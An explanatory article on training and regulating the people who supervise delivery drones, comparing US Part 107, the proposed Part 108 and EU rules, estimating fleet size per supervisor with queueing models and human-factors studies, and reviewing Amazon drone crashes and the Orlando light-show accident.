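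Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually belong to the "specific" category. For a few standard types of flight in this category, the EU has set the conditions in advance, and pilots must pass a theory exam and a practical skills assessment. Practical training covers abnormal situations such as losing the radio link. The standard scenario for flights beyond sight applies only in thinly populated places where the company controls access to the ground below, which rules out deliveries to suburban gardens.

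A delivery company normally has to assess its risks and apply to the national aviation authority, which sets the pilots' training requirements as part of the approval. The usual assessment method has three levels for crew training. At the lowest level, the company declares that it has trained its crew. At the middle level, it must have a syllabus and provide theory and practice. At the highest level, an independent body must approve the syllabus and check what the crew can do. A company that has proved its competence can get a certificate to approve some of its own operations.

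| | US Part 107 | US Part 108, as proposed | EU "specific" category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge of the flight | Certified remote pilot | Flight coordinator, without an FAA certificate | Remote pilot |
| Knowledge test | Set by the FAA | Left to the company | Set by the EU for standard flights, otherwise by the approval |
| Practical test | None | None set by the FAA | Required for standard flights, otherwise depends on the approval |
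| Several drones at once | Needs a waiver | FAA judges each proposal | Depends on the approval |

The regulation also requires every pilot in this category to have certain competences, including managing the automation, managing workload, and handing over to a colleague. These competences are more relevant to supervising a fleet than anything in the Part 107 test. But the EU has no common practical test for fleet supervision, so two national authorities could accept quite different courses for the same job. The main advantage of the EU rules over the US proposal is the independent check, which they require only for the riskiest flights.

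### The argument over certificates

AUVSI, a drone industry association, supports moving responsibility and training decisions to the company. Its *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* describes the existing waivers and exemptions as a patchwork that has kept useful services from growing. There is also a good case for letting companies decide on training, because a 60-question test on airspace and weather shows little about whether someone can supervise 20 deliveries, whereas a company can build a course around its own drones, screens and past failures.

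This arrangement is weak because the company would also decide who passes. It has a reason to pass people when it is short of staff, as the Army's drone school did when senior leaders pressed it to get students through. Commercial UAV News' *The notice of proposed rulemaking for Part 108 is finally here* describes the change as a move from individual certification to "organizational accountability". That works only if someone outside the company looks at the results. The FAA could leave the course to the company and still send an examiner to test a sample of its coordinators on failures they have not practised.

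Some drone pilots want separate rules for simpler flights. The proposal in DroneXL's *FAA forgot drone pilot in Part 108* (2025) would keep a certified remote pilot in charge of low-risk flights beyond sight that the pilot steers by hand or programs with a simple route, as in mapping. These pilots have a direct interest, because Part 108 would stop them applying for the waivers they use now, but they would leave most of the new system for automated fleets unchanged. Their proposal is still reasonable, since someone who steers by hand needs skills that a flight coordinator does not.

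The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots and others who fly low, argues in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft. At present, a drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas.

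The FAA's answer is that drones would yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. That protects pilots who have the equipment but does little for a crop-duster pilot without it, who would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it. The coordinator might not know the crop-duster was there, and better training could not make it appear on the coordinator's screen.

The rule would also complicate training. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) reports that many commenters argued that right-of-way rules that change from place to place would cause confusion. The drone would apply these rules automatically, but a coordinator would need to know them well enough to notice when it applied the wrong one. AVweb reports that GAO has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

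Delay also hurts the companies. Keller Cliffton, chief executive of the delivery company Zipline, told an industry event in July 2026 that investors need to know what the rules will be. This is a good reason to publish a rule, but it doesn't help to decide how much training the rule should require.

### How many drones one person can handle

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed a simple estimate for robots in the early 2000s. It uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it before it can work alone again. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is:

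fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery drone can fly for nine and a half minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes 30 seconds. While one drone flies unattended, the supervisor has time to deal with 19 others (570 seconds ÷ 30 seconds). Including the first drone, the fan-out is 20.

That result is an upper limit, because it requires the drones to request help in perfect rotation, one every 30 seconds, and the supervisor to work without a pause. Real requests arrive unevenly, so drones sometimes have to wait, and at other times the supervisor has nothing to do.

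Engineers use a standard queueing model for one mechanic who looks after many machines that break down at random. The figures below come from applying this model to the drones. The averages are still nine and a half minutes and 30 seconds, but both times now vary at random, and the supervisor answers requests in the order they arrive.

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
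|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 21 seconds |
| 14 | 66% | 39 seconds |
| 20 | 87% | 93 seconds |

With 20 drones, the average request waits for over a minute and a half, three times as long as it takes to answer. That may be acceptable if the supervisor has to check whether a garden is clear, because the drone can hover for a while, but it is far too long if a helicopter is approaching.

The model still assumes that the drones run into trouble independently. If a storm means all 20 need instructions at once, the last one waits nine and a half minutes, and its battery may be running low by then. Waymo's robotaxis caused the same kind of queue during the San Francisco power failure, although cars can wait on the ground.

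Training changes the formula's estimate only by shortening interaction time. If a company taught its staff to answer in 20 seconds instead of 30, the estimated fan-out would rise from 20 to 29. The company could then give each person nine more drones even if the faster answers were worse, so any useful measure of capacity also has to count mistakes.

### Experiments with several vehicles

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied the waiting problem in a 2008 paper in an IEEE journal, using a simulation of several drones. When they included the time that drones spent waiting for the operator, the predicted number that one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent. The largest source of delay was the operator's failure to notice that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator only handled exceptions, these lapses reduced the estimate by 36 per cent.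 That would cut the 20 drones in the example above to about 13.

This result matters for training because the formula assumes that a coordinator attends to each drone as soon as it needs attention. A coordinator could handle every request quickly in a test and still fail at work to notice a drone that had gone off course without triggering an alert. Practice with such silent failures might shorten the delay in noticing them, as it did for the Berlin students who saw their diagnostic aid miss faults. A clearer display might also shorten it.

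In a 2007 experiment published in *Human Factors*, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles each. The missiles flew themselves, but the participants had to redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance starts to fall sharply once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the queueing example, an operator reaches that level with about 15 drones, below the fan-out of 20.

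The type of automation also affects how many vehicles people can manage. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated military drones while searching for targets and watching for system faults. An autopilot and audible alerts each improved performance, but the autopilot helped with more of the tasks. An autopilot may therefore let a pilot easily manage two drones that would be difficult to fly by hand.

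People have also supervised far larger groups. In the final field exercise of a US defence research programme, one commander directed a swarm of 100 ground and air robots at an Army training site. Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Because this result comes from one person who belonged to the team running the swarm, it doesn't establish that a newly hired coordinator could supervise 100 deliveries, or do so safely every day.

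None of these experiments compared people trained in different ways, so they can't be used to estimate how many more drones one person could supervise after better training. An employer could measure this by training two groups differently, then testing both with the same fleet several months later. The test should include a burst of requests and a drone that fails without raising an alert.

### Two drones and one crane

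On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. The company's ground crew had looked for obstacles from a rooftop at about 6:58 that morning and found none. Builders put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the crew's next scan was not due until about midday. The crane reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. These details come from the NTSB's factual account, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports as *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025).

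The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03. The second did not leave the delivery centre until 9:56:25, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). Anyone monitoring the flights therefore had over seven minutes to keep the second drone on the ground. Even without knowing about the crane, they would have had enough reason to do so if they knew that a drone had vanished on that route and that another was about to follow it.

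The NTSB's two accounts do not describe a remote pilot, what the monitoring screen showed or how Amazon trained its staff, so it is unclear whether anyone received an alert, had authority to stop departures or was busy with other drones. If someone saw that contact had been lost and let the next drone take off, a drill in holding departures after an unexplained loss of contact might have prevented the second collision. If the screen showed nothing unusual, Amazon needed to change the screen. Software could also hold departures on the route automatically, even if the supervisor had 19 other drones to watch.

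Training the monitor would probably not have prevented the first collision. The crane was missing from Amazon's information about the route, and more frequent scans or better sensors on the drone were more likely to find it. According to DroneDJ, Amazon told CNN that its review had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, but that it had added better visual inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. Deliveries were due to resume two days after the crash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

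### Cables, and a show with 43 drones out of control

Thin cables are a harder problem for a remote monitor. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone hit one in Waco, Texas. The damage was minor and the NTSB decided not to investigate, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. On 20 November 2026 another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage.

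Before the crash, the customer, Jim Brennan, realised that the drone was under a wire and about to fly up into it, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Michael Healander, who runs Airspace Link, a company that coordinates drone traffic, including Amazon's, said in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that a pilot monitors these drones from a distance. He suggested putting more detection equipment on the aircraft, since some low obstacles are not mapped well enough.

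His remedy makes more sense than asking the monitor to watch more closely. To prevent the crash, the monitor would have had to be watching that drone among any others, spot a thin cable on video and stop the climb within seconds. Early reports did not describe the monitor's view or training. The FAA opened an investigation. Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026) reported on 23 November that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) later described both agencies as investigating.

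Investigators looked more closely at the person in charge after a drone badly injured a seven-year-old boy at a light show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. According to the NTSB's final report, described in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the show's flight area was 59 feet out of place, and the pilot had not updated the virtual boundary meant to keep the drones away from spectators. The pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show, and later told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards.

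The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. More practice in deciding when to stop might have helped, provided it included cases where stopping was also risky. The pilot thought that another five or ten minutes of "pushback" and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference. The company, Sky Elements, now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, locked flight settings and an independent check of the show's set-up.
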